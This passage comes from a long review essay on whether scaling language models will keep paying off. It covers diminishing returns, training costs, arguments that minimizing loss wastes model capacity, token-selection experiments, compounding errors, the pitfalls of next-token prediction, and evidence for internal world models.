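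They traced the cancellation to the gradients. After the bend, the change in each token's loss closely matched what its own gradient predicted, and gradients from different tokens were almost completely opposed. The loss surface had also become flatter, which counts against the other explanation they considered, that sharper curvature was making the steps overshoot. Larger models had less cancellation after the bend, probably because they have more parameters that the gradients of many tokens would move in the same direction, and so more ways to improve on all those tokens at once.

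Mircea and colleagues hope that a training method could reduce the conflict directly, which would give some of the benefit of scale without the cost, but they did not test one. Some of the conflict may be unavoidable, because the gradients cancel completely, by definition, at any point where the average loss can fall no further. The detailed measurements come from models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

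### Returns diminished from the start

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. The economist Scott Sumner wrote in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* that this did not surprise him, because someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks already knows a lot of economics, and reading a hundred more would probably not even double that knowledge.

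Gwern replied in the comments that returns to scale had always diminished. Researchers had measured how fast, and they used the resulting power laws to design their models. A model would be news only if it did worse than the power law predicted, a point that *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, on Gwern's site, also makes. The rumours about Orion did not show whether that had happened. The training run might have failed, or the loss might have been higher than forecast. The loss might have been on target but scores on tests had stopped rising, or the scores might have risen and users didn't care. The model might also not have been much bigger. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, so a subtle gain would have been normal with only ten times as much.

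This is a good answer to the claim that diminishing returns prove scaling has stopped working. It does not answer the objection about cost, because a model can perform exactly as the scaling laws predict and still not be worth the money. Gwern and Ord hardly disagree on the facts. Ord also describes the laws as smooth and long-lasting, and calls them evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

### What a gain is worth

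Equal falls in loss don't always bring equal gains in capability. Halving the loss from 6 to 3, as in Ord's example, cuts perplexity from about 400 to 20, a much bigger change than "twice as accurate" suggests. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher with a loss only about 0.03 lower. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* points to experiments in which models fine-tuned for classification kept improving as their loss approached the floor.

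In his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts much of the critics' premise. He writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But he says the value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so heavy spending can still make sense.

If intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds a step of the same size. At constant prices, spending ten times as much pays for itself if the new step is worth at least ten times as much as the last one. The dispute therefore depends on whether it is worth that much, which no scaling law can settle.

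Ord concedes that further scaling might be worth its cost. He thinks the scaling laws so impressed Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, because they saw that a company could afford training runs thousands of times larger than any so far, and that the result might be a system able to replace more than half of human labour. If each model earns enough to pay for training the next, developers can continue until they run short of something money cannot quickly buy, such as power, chips or data. They might also build systems that find better algorithms themselves, after which the old cost curve would no longer apply.

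In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) doubts that most users will want to pay for better models. Raffel borrows a comparison with the Boeing 747 from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. When Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, airliners had been getting faster and larger for years, and the company's main project was a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the cost and the noise. Language models may likewise stop improving once they are good enough, even though better ones remain technically possible.

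Raffel's examples are everyday tasks. Getting a taco recipe doesn't require a model that can disprove an Erdős conjecture. When the programmer Simon Willison asked the model Fable to fix a small display bug, it built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots before changing two lines of code. A weaker model with suitable tools might have done the job better.

This is a persuasive account of where much of the demand for AI may settle. It is less persuasive about frontier models, because revenue from a few very valuable tasks could fund them even if most people use cheaper ones. A better model may solve a problem that no earlier model could, whereas a faster airliner only saves time on a trip that passengers could already make. The price of a given level of AI ability has also been falling quickly, unlike the price of supersonic tickets.

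### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between compute and performance is weaker than believers in scaling assume. She gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, does better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker also plotted two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and found that compact models consistently overtook bigger predecessors.

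Hooker credits gains to techniques that add little training compute. These include fine-tuning models on instructions, training them on people's preferences, letting them reason step by step or look up documents, and training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation.

Parameter count is a poor measure of scale, though. A model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 180 billion if it is trained on 22.5 times as much text. Gwern attributes much of the surprising improvement in small models to developers training them on far more data than anyone had expected in 2020. Some of these victories therefore also come from scaling, with the money spent on data instead of size.

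The comparisons also set newer small models against older large ones. They show that methods improved, but a developer can use most of the same methods on a large model. To show that size no longer matters, one would have to compare small and large models built in the same way at the same time. Distillation even needs a large model to begin with. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* described a period when leading models shrank, but its author did not expect the trend to last. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

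Better algorithms reduce the compute that scaling requires. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, analyzed over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 2 to 22 months. Ord objects that such progress only lowers the starting amount of compute. If each gain takes exponentially more compute, that remains true after a year of better algorithms, though the starting amount is about a third of what it was.

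That is right about the shape of the curve, but the compute needed for a given result can keep falling. By the estimates Ord uses, compute grew fourfold a year and better methods cut the amount needed by a factor of three each year, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes less than six years and a 49-fold increase about a year and a half. Ord therefore finds progress impressive over time but not per unit of resources. Progress over time will stay impressive only if compute keeps growing and methods keep improving.

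Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss on held-out text, and that performance on tasks is much more erratic. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the scaling pattern. This weakens forecasts of small gains as much as confident forecasts of large ones.

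In a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *'Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans'*, Hooker went further and said that scaling laws "are broken now". Her explanation was more modest. She said pretraining might still bring some gains, but she did not think anyone would make a model four times larger in the following year. She still sees good returns from reinforcement learning, which Ord considers very inefficient, and from letting models compute for longer on a problem. Her company, Adaption Labs, builds systems that keep learning as people use them. Someone could agree with Hooker on all of this and still expect large gains in capability, as long as developers put their compute into methods other than pretraining larger models.

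### A forecast in dollars

In *Scaling AI* (2023), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), turned the argument about costs into a forecast. He started from OpenAI's data on how often GPT models of different sizes solved a set of 23 programming problems, assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, and extended the curve.

| Training budget | Forecast share of attempts that succeed |
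|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% |

The forecast was out of date as a guide to AI's abilities before CSET published it. A system using GPT-4 with some adaptations already held the record on the same programming benchmark, at 94.4%. By Lohn's curve, matching that score through scale alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Lohn pointed this out himself and concluded that researchers were getting more from inventive use of existing models than from larger ones.

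The curve is harder to judge as a forecast of plain scaling, because developers changed their methods as they raised their budgets. It also rests on very few problems. Scores on any one test must flatten as they approach 100%, so going from $1 billion to $1 trillion adds only 11 points, but it cuts failures by more than half, from 20% to 9%. A harder test might show a much larger difference between the same two models.

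Lohn also suggested that diminishing returns were already making companies reluctant to spend more. His evidence was that growth in the compute of the largest models had slowed, that the gap between GPT releases had doubled each time, and that OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5. This part of the forecast has held up poorly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, and its *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. Three years after Lohn's forecast, rising costs had not yet stopped companies from spending more. This does not prove that the gains were worth the money, because companies can overpay.

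## The case that lower loss on data is the wrong goal

Ord, Coveney and Succi object to the resources needed to lower loss. A more basic objection is that lower loss is the wrong goal, because a model achieves it by learning whatever is predictable in its data, and most of that may be useless. The blogger Taylor G. Lunt makes this case in *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*. In *Halfhaven Digest #4*, Lunt (2025) says the essay explains why language models, and self-supervised learning as a whole, are dead ends that won't lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

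### Lunt's argument

The essay is informal, but its reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. Training on loss rewards a model for every pattern that helps it predict the data, whatever the pattern is about.
2. Most patterns, in text and in the world, are useless to people.
3. A model has limited capacity, and its developers have limited compute.
4. A model that has to learn every pattern will therefore do worse at what matters than one that picks out what matters and ignores the rest.
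5. Later training can't repair this, because it has to work with the abstractions the model has already formed.

Lunt doesn't accuse language models of blind memorising. They do form abstractions, on this view, but as readily about trivia as about anything important.

The main example is chess. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the next move in every recorded game, by amateurs and grandmasters alike. The model would learn to play well, but to predict all the moves it would also have to learn the mistakes weak players make and the openings that were in fashion in the 1960s. The recorded games take up several gigabytes. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, fits into 3 to 4 megabytes by Lunt's count, so the part the developer wanted, the ability to play well, is less than a thousandth of the whole. Chess notation is also unusually clean data, and Lunt guesses that the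 ratio would be a million or a billion to one for a model that had to learn the game from videos.

Lunt prefers "specializable" intelligence, meaning a system that knows basics such as language, vision and logic, and becomes good at a particular task when it needs to. People work this way. A seven-year-old learns from an addition problem but ignores a calculus problem rather than memorising the shapes of its symbols. In one psychology experiment, people became experts at telling apart "greebles", invented objects about as complicated as faces, and came to recognise them as wholes rather than part by part.

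### Why Lunt rejects the usual remedies

Lunt agrees that when a model learns too much that doesn't matter, giving it better data helps in practice. But a collection of grandmaster games is still far larger than Stockfish, and removing the rest would require knowing which patterns matter. Preparing perfect data would require the intelligence that the developer is trying to create.

Lunt sees synthetic data, text written by another model, as just another way to get somewhat cleaner data. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They want agents that never stop learning from experience. Lunt considers such continual learning necessary but not sufficient, because a model that tries to learn everything would keep doing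 so.

Lunt argues that human feedback comes too late, because pretraining has already shaped how the model thinks. Using a smaller model as the judge would limit the larger model to the smaller one's judgement. Learning from examples in the prompt is too shallow, because it doesn't change the parameters, where Lunt thinks a model keeps the abstractions it reasons with.

Lunt also expects researchers to overlook better methods. A system that ignores useless patterns will predict ordinary text worse than one that learns them all, so anyone who compares the two on loss will report the better system as a failure.

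Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a similar complaint but is more hopeful. In 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a model of perhaps a few billion parameters that lacks most encyclopedic knowledge but can reason, use tools and look up facts when it needs them. He thinks today's models are so large partly because they have to memorise an internet full of rubbish, and that relying on memory may even hold them back. Unlike Lunt, he expects better data to solve much of the problem. Existing models could help select text that teaches thinking, and a small model could then be trained on it.

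### Does a general model have to be worse?

Lunt uses the "no free lunch" theorem to argue for a trade-off between general and specialised systems. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* that all methods of searching for a best solution perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible problems. Lunt relies on a consequence they describe in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), which is that a method that does better on one class of problems does worse on another.

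A version of this applies to learning too. Suppose a lamp has flashed red, green, red, green, and a learner has to guess the next colour. If every possible sequence is equally likely, half of those that begin this way continue with red and half with green. No rule for guessing, including continuing the pattern, works better than a coin toss.

But nobody could learn anything in a world like that. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that an average over all possible datasets is almost entirely an average over noise. At most one in 524,288 bit sequences of a given length has a description even 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data compresses far better, and a learner that prefers simple explanations can do well on many kinds of it. To demonstrate this, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images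 and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised to new cases.

Igel and Toussaint (2004) show in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that all methods perform equally well on a set of problems exactly when shuffling the values of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. Real problems don't meet this condition. For example, shuffling the days in a year of temperature readings gives a record that no climate would produce.

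So the theorem doesn't show that a model must give up skill at mathematics to learn football results. When two subjects share structure, learning one can help with the other, as in Sutskever's argument about joint compression.

A more modest version of Lunt's claim assumes only that resources are limited. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that a system that puts all its capacity into a few tasks will usually beat one that spreads the same capacity over many. Training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can hurt when they require conflicting changes to the parameters. Their example is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict those shapes as well.

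They also deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful sense. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, objected that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. They replied that people, with limited memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

This argument resembles Lunt's, but Goldfeder and colleagues recommend self-supervised learning, which Lunt rejects. They think it provides the general knowledge a system needs to specialise quickly. They would have the model predict a compact description of the situation instead of every pixel or token, so that it could skip irrelevant detail. They also note that some large models already send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, so one system can be broad overall and still have specialised parts. Limited resources therefore make generality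 harder to achieve, but a model can still be both general and good.

### What the chess comparison leaves out

Lunt's numbers for chess are rough. Lichess recorded about a billion games in ten months of 2023, which would take up far more than several gigabytes, and recent versions of Stockfish are larger than 4 megabytes because they include a neural network. With better figures, the games would still take up far more space than the program, but the program's size is a poor measure of what it takes to play well.

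Stockfish works out good moves during the game instead of storing them. According to *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), it combines a traditional search with a compact network that evaluates positions. The search goes through the program's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the program's next moves, and so on. With 30 legal moves a turn, looking ahead two moves for each side means 810,000 positions, although the program skips many that can't affect its choice. A model that outputs its move immediately would need to have learned in advance much of what Stockfish recomputes every turn.

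A network can take over some of this work. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) built a transformer that played better than AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, with an eighth of the computation. It also recognised trapped pieces and fortresses, which conventional engines often misjudge. Monroe and Chalmers credit a way of representing positions that suits chess, and conclude that such specialised design can largely replace scale. That supports Lunt's preference for specialists, but it gives little evidence about how small a chess player's knowledge can be.

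The argument about capacity depends more on how much a language model can store. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that figure at about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and at its final loss each token still took about 2.8 bits to encode. Its training text, even compressed, therefore came to about 56 bits per parameter, nearly 30 times what the model could store. Lunt is right that capacity is tight, but a model with so little room has to leave out most of its training text, and training on loss keeps whatever improves prediction most.

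By the same rough measure, 4 megabytes would fit into 16 million parameters, about 0.02% of Chinchilla, so useful knowledge can fit alongside a great deal of trivia. The difficulty is that a model learns common patterns before rare ones, regardless of how useful they are, as in Michaud's account of skills. Allen-Zhu and Li found that large amounts of junk text reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored. Putting the source website's name at the start of each document removed much of the harm, because the model could learn which sources were worth remembering.

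### Models that outplay their teachers

A model trained on the games of weak players can play better than any of them, even though it will pick up their mistakes, as Lunt says. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on Lichess games, excluding games by players above a rating cap. They gave the models only the written moves and the results, not the rules or the board. With a cap of 1000 or 1300, the models reached a rating of about 1500.

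They managed this because different players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the others split evenly among four bad ones. A perfect predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.40 and each bad one 0.15. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it makes mistakes as often as the players it learned from. Developers can make it favour likely moves by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results, so the best move rises from 40% to 64%. Near zero, it plays the best move almost every time.

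Sampling at low temperature in effect takes a vote among the players the model learned from. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their simplified setting, where every player contributes equally, a perfect imitator at normal temperature can't beat the best player, because its results are an average of all the players' results. They also found that most of the improvement from lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if weaker players mostly lose through occasional blunders.

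Voting can't correct mistakes that most of the players share. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers suspect that those games were not varied enough. They also warn that voting only removes errors, so it gives no reason to expect solutions that a human expert could never have devised. A rating of 1500 is slightly below the easiest Stockfish setting in the study.

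This weakens one of Lunt's complaints, that a model may not give its best moves unless the user tells it to pretend to be the champion Magnus Carlsen. In these experiments, changing one number was enough to produce much better play. But the experiments don't show that a model trained on amateur games could reach Stockfish's level.

### Training only on useful tokens

Researchers have tested selective learning more directly by choosing which tokens a model learns to predict. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) first tracked the loss on individual tokens while training a small model on mathematical web pages. The loss fell clearly on only 26% of tokens. It was already low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

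They then trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text. For every token in the web pages, they subtracted the reference model's loss from the loss of the model in training. A large difference means that the token is learnable and that the model hasn't learned it yet. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Token | Loss of the model in training | Loss of the reference model | Difference | Train on it? |
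|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step in a proof | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| A random username | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 | No |
| "of" after "a cup" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | No |

The username has the highest loss, but even a well-trained model can't predict it, so there is little to learn from it. Lin and colleagues trained only on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the largest differences between the two models' losses. Compared with ordinary training on the same pages, this raised average math test scores from 21.6% to 38.1% for a model with about 1 billion parameters, and from 55.8% to 66.2% for one with 7 billion. Lower loss on the chosen tokens correlated with better scores, but lower loss on the rejected tokens correlated with worse ones.

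This is the best evidence for Lunt's central claim. Much of what ordinary training teaches is useless for a given purpose, and skipping it helps. The evidence also shows that researchers don't dismiss a method just because it neglects some of the loss.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the judgement that went into the chosen text. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages, without any specially chosen text, selection added at most 3.3 points on a similar set of tests, compared with 16.5 in the main experiment. This fits Lunt's point that good data already contains a decision about what is worth learning. That doesn't mean the decision takes a superintelligence, since half a billion well-chosen tokens were enough to steer training on 15 billion.

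The larger model started as Mistral 7B, a general language model. After training on 10.5 billion selected tokens, it scored 66.2%, close to the 68.4% scored by DeepSeekMath, which had trained on 500 billion tokens of mathematical text. A model that began by learning indiscriminately could evidently still specialise quickly, which is evidence against the claim that later training can't repair the damage.

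Other tests of selection have found smaller gains. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) reports on the Rho-1 method in fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The overall score rose from 28.7% to 29.8% because the model lost less of its general ability, but the score on mathematics, the target of the training, fell from 16.7% to 14.7%. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) describes a method that selects whole documents for both quality and variety, taking 1.5 trillion tokens from a large web collection. Models trained on this selection scored 2.6% higher on average than models trained on the full collection. These gains are useful, but far smaller than the thousand-to-one ratio in the chess example might suggest.

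Leaving a token out of the loss also doesn't remove its influence on training. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that a model learns to predict each token and also uses it as context for predicting later ones. They replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with plausible but wrong ones, and told the training program exactly which ones were wrong. Dropping the loss on those tokens undid none of the damage, because the model still read them as context. Marking them as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of it.

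Their work also suggests a problem with synthetic data that Lunt doesn't mention. A human writer chooses words that fit both what came before and what comes after, whereas a model writes each word to fit only what came before. When Yuan and colleagues had a model write 32 tokens in the middle of a human text, the next human token was harder to predict than it was after 32 random tokens. Synthetic text may therefore be poor material for learning how one part of a text depends on another, even if it is clean and easy to predict.

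Developers can keep a model from learning a whole subject if their filter is good enough. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) say, much as Lunt does, that pretraining gives models abilities "essentially indiscriminately". They removed medical tokens from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model ended up about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, and it did no better than chance on two medical exams. Its scores in other subjects did not noticeably suffer. The experiment shows that developers can decide in some detail what a model learns while still training it to predict text. Because it was meant to make models safer rather than more capable, it doesn't show whether the freed capacity made the model better at anything else.

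### Waste or a ceiling

In at least one kind of model, lowering the loss eventually stops improving performance on tasks. *UltraBERT* (2026) studied encoders, which learn by filling in hidden words in a passage and which developers use for tasks such as search and classification. The loss of encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters fell throughout training on 8.8 trillion tokens, but their performance on tasks stopped improving after 1 to 2 trillion. Comparable studies have not found this in models that write text, such as GPT and Claude, so the result shows that lower loss can stop helping, but not that it has stopped helping those models.

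For those models, the dispute is about how much the waste matters. In the comments on *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a reader pointed out that AI systems have vastly more data and compute than a person, so they could end up with more knowledge of the world even if their learning method were hundreds of times weaker than the brain's. Lunt agreed that enough data and compute would overcome the inefficiency, but suspected that today's models are too inefficient for this to be practical, and admitted to having no proof.

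That is a large concession. If a method wastes 99.9% of its effort, and that share stays the same as models grow, the waste makes progress inefficient but doesn't stop it. Waste would limit progress only if the useful share kept shrinking, so that models had to learn more and more trivia before each new valuable skill. That could happen if valuable skills are much rarer in text than useless patterns, but Lunt doesn't show that it does, and developers can reduce the trivia by choosing better data.

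The same reader questioned the claim that a weaker judge can't improve a stronger model. It is often much easier to find a mistake in a proof than to write the proof, so a small model that rejects a large one's errors could help it become better than either model is now. Models could also attempt problems and then train on the attempts that succeed. Lunt accepted this for specific, objective judgements, and objected only to trusting a small model's general sense of what is good. Lunt compared the small model to a kindergartner, who couldn't grade a high-school mathematics test even with the teacher's answers. The exception for objective judgements is large because it includes mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the work. Whether Lunt's objection applies to reinforcement learning on such tasks depends on how much it adds to what the model learned in pretraining.

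The reader also mentioned that models had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems without any change to their parameters. Lunt dismissed this because nobody outside the companies knows what similar problems were in the training data, and the same models failed at kindergarten worksheets. Lunt was less sure about the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and suggested unfamiliar games as a better test. GPT-6 Astra has since all but solved that FrontierMath tier, and the solutions to the long-open problems that models helped settle in 2026 can't have been in anyone's training data. These models began with the indiscriminate pretraining that Lunt describes, which may have made them far more expensive than necessary but did not stop them from doing difficult new mathematics.

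## What next-token training may fail to teach

Lunt complains that language models learn too much, while other critics worry that they fail to learn some things, such as how to plan ahead or keep track of the situation a text describes. These objections concern the training objective, which is to predict the next token. Another objection, about how a network stores ideas, concerns the optimiser, gradient descent, although having one fixed objective may also be partly responsible. The best-known objection is about how a finished model writes, rather than about the objective or the optimiser.

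### Errors that build up

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, does not expect scaling language models to produce human-level AI. (He would rather build systems that predict abstract descriptions than tokens.) One of his arguments is a short calculation. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text on which it bases the next. Suppose each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and the model can never repair a mistake. The probability that an answer of n tokens is entirely right is then

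(1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, one of 200 tokens 13% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 times. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) quotes LeCun's description of such models as "exponentially diverging diffusion processes".

The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions rarely hold. One is that any departure from a single correct answer is an error, though most questions have many acceptable answers. Another is that every token has the same error rate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in the few tokens where the model makes a real decision, and that grammar and context nearly determine the rest. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer have an error rate of 1% and the others 0.001%, the whole answer is right 81%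 of the time. This improvement comes from having fewer errors overall (about 0.2 expected, instead of 10 if every token had a 1% error rate), not from concentrating them. The objection therefore works only if longer answers don't need many more key decisions.

Errors may also depend on one another. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which mistakes left in the text raise the chance of later ones. If the error rate starts at 1% and grows by a hundredth of its current value at each step, it reaches 2.7% by step 100. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody fitted the model to data.

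The assumption that matters most is that mistakes are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds it into a formal version of the argument, in which later tokens can never undo an error. *Faith and Fate* (2023) allows for recovery. Suppose a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a wrong one gets back on track with probability c. Over many steps, the share that are on track settles at

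c / (c + e)

With e at 1% and c at 10%, that share is 91%, however long the reasoning gets. If c is only 0.1%, the share is 9%. *Faith and Fate* presents the formula as a limitation because it considers models that recover only by luck. But a model that checks its work can recover much more often, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes mid-answer correction as routine. Developers can also use a separate program to look for errors and have the model try again.

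LeCun's calculation is therefore a good reason to build checking into a system, but it doesn't limit how long a correct answer can be. The models that helped settle long-open mathematical problems in 2026 could hardly have done so if every token had carried an independent 1% risk of ruining the argument. The calculation also applies to any system that writes one token at a time, whether it learned from human text or from reinforcement learning, so it is little help in judging prediction as a way of learning.

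### When the correct prefix gives the answer away

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the argument about compounding errors assumes training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. They found a simple task where training fails to produce one.

The cause is "teacher forcing", which means that during training the model always receives the true preceding text, as in the "cup of tea" example. When people use the model, it continues its own text instead. If the true beginning of an answer makes the rest easy to predict, the model may never learn to find that beginning.

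The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central point. The model receives the connections in random order, followed by the centre and the goal, which is the end of one arm. For example:

- Connections: 90→26, 7→31, 4→58, 7→12, 31→4, 12→90
- Start: 7
- Goal: 26
- Answer: 7, 12, 90, 26

This is easy to solve backwards. Only 90 leads to 26, only 12 leads to 90, and only 7 leads to 12. To write the answer forwards, however, the model has to identify 12 as the right first step before writing anything else.

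Teacher forcing lets the model avoid learning this. To predict 90 during training, the model is already given "7, 12" and only needs to look up the connection that starts with 12. It can find 26 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The trick doesn't work for the first step, and by then the other tokens no longer guide the model, so it has to discover the whole backward search from one token. If there are ten candidate operations for each of four backward steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations gives the right answer. Getting three steps right is no better than guessing, so gradient descent has no small improvements to follow.

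Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba model (a different network design) on 200,000 examples. The models learned to fit the training examples in most cases, but did no better on new graphs of the same shape than if they had picked an arm at random. These are the results for the largest transformer, GPT-2 Large:

| Graph | Random guess | Ordinary training | Predicting all tokens at once | Writing the path backwards |
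|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 points per path | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, 5 points | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, 5 points | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 points | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 points | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

To check whether the models were using the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models followed the arm it started to the end at least 95% of the time, whether or not that arm led to the goal. When a small transformer received the correct first step, its accuracy barely fell even on paths of 40 points, so errors compounding over long paths can't explain the failure.

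The multi-token fix, "teacherless" training, replaces the true answer in the input with meaningless placeholders, so the model has to predict every step from the graph alone. The model learned the last steps first and worked back towards the start, which suggests that it had learned the backward solution. But the method is unreliable. On harder graphs, GPT-2 Large couldn't fit the training examples, and the models without pretraining succeeded only on the easiest graph.

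The network and the optimiser stayed the same in these comparisons, so the objective caused the failure. A next-token predictor can represent the right answer, since a perfect one would pick the right first step, but under teacher forcing gradient descent has no gradual way to learn that solution.

It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest plot twists as an example. An author must decide that a traitor is really a double agent before writing the betrayal, but a model in training can predict the explanation from the betrayal it has just read. It might then learn to write arbitrary twists and explain them afterwards. This is a conjecture, and they did not test the larger models available at the time.

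The last column of the table also suggests a way around the problem. A model that can write notes before it answers can trace the path backwards in them, which turns one nearly impossible prediction into several easy ones. Reinforcement learning removes teacher forcing, because the model continues its own text, but that wouldn't make the task learnable without the notes. If the model had to name the first step immediately, it would be right half the time on a two-armed graph whichever arm it chose, so it would learn nothing from the reward.

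Ordinary prediction training can also produce some planning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that represented how a line of text would end before writing the words leading up to it. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites evidence that a model's internal activity after reading a prompt contains information about the whole response. So although failure on the star graph disproves the claim that next-token training can teach any task, it doesn't show that such training never teaches planning.

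### Othello and the streets of Manhattan

In this debate, a world model is a network's internal representation of the situation a text is about, which the network uses to make predictions. For a list of moves in a board game, it would represent the position on the board. If networks form such models, they are doing more than memorising which tokens tend to follow which.

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it only the names of the squares, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When they excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training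 games, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the state of the board from the model's internal activity. At best, it misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model.

A probe might show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for predictions based on the old board. The method worked equally well on positions that can't occur in a legal game.

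Later work strengthened the result. Other researchers found that even a simple linear probe can read the board if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and found similar representations of the board in all of them.

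Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, objected that predicting legal moves is little evidence that a model keeps track of the game. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where the players only fill the grid. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

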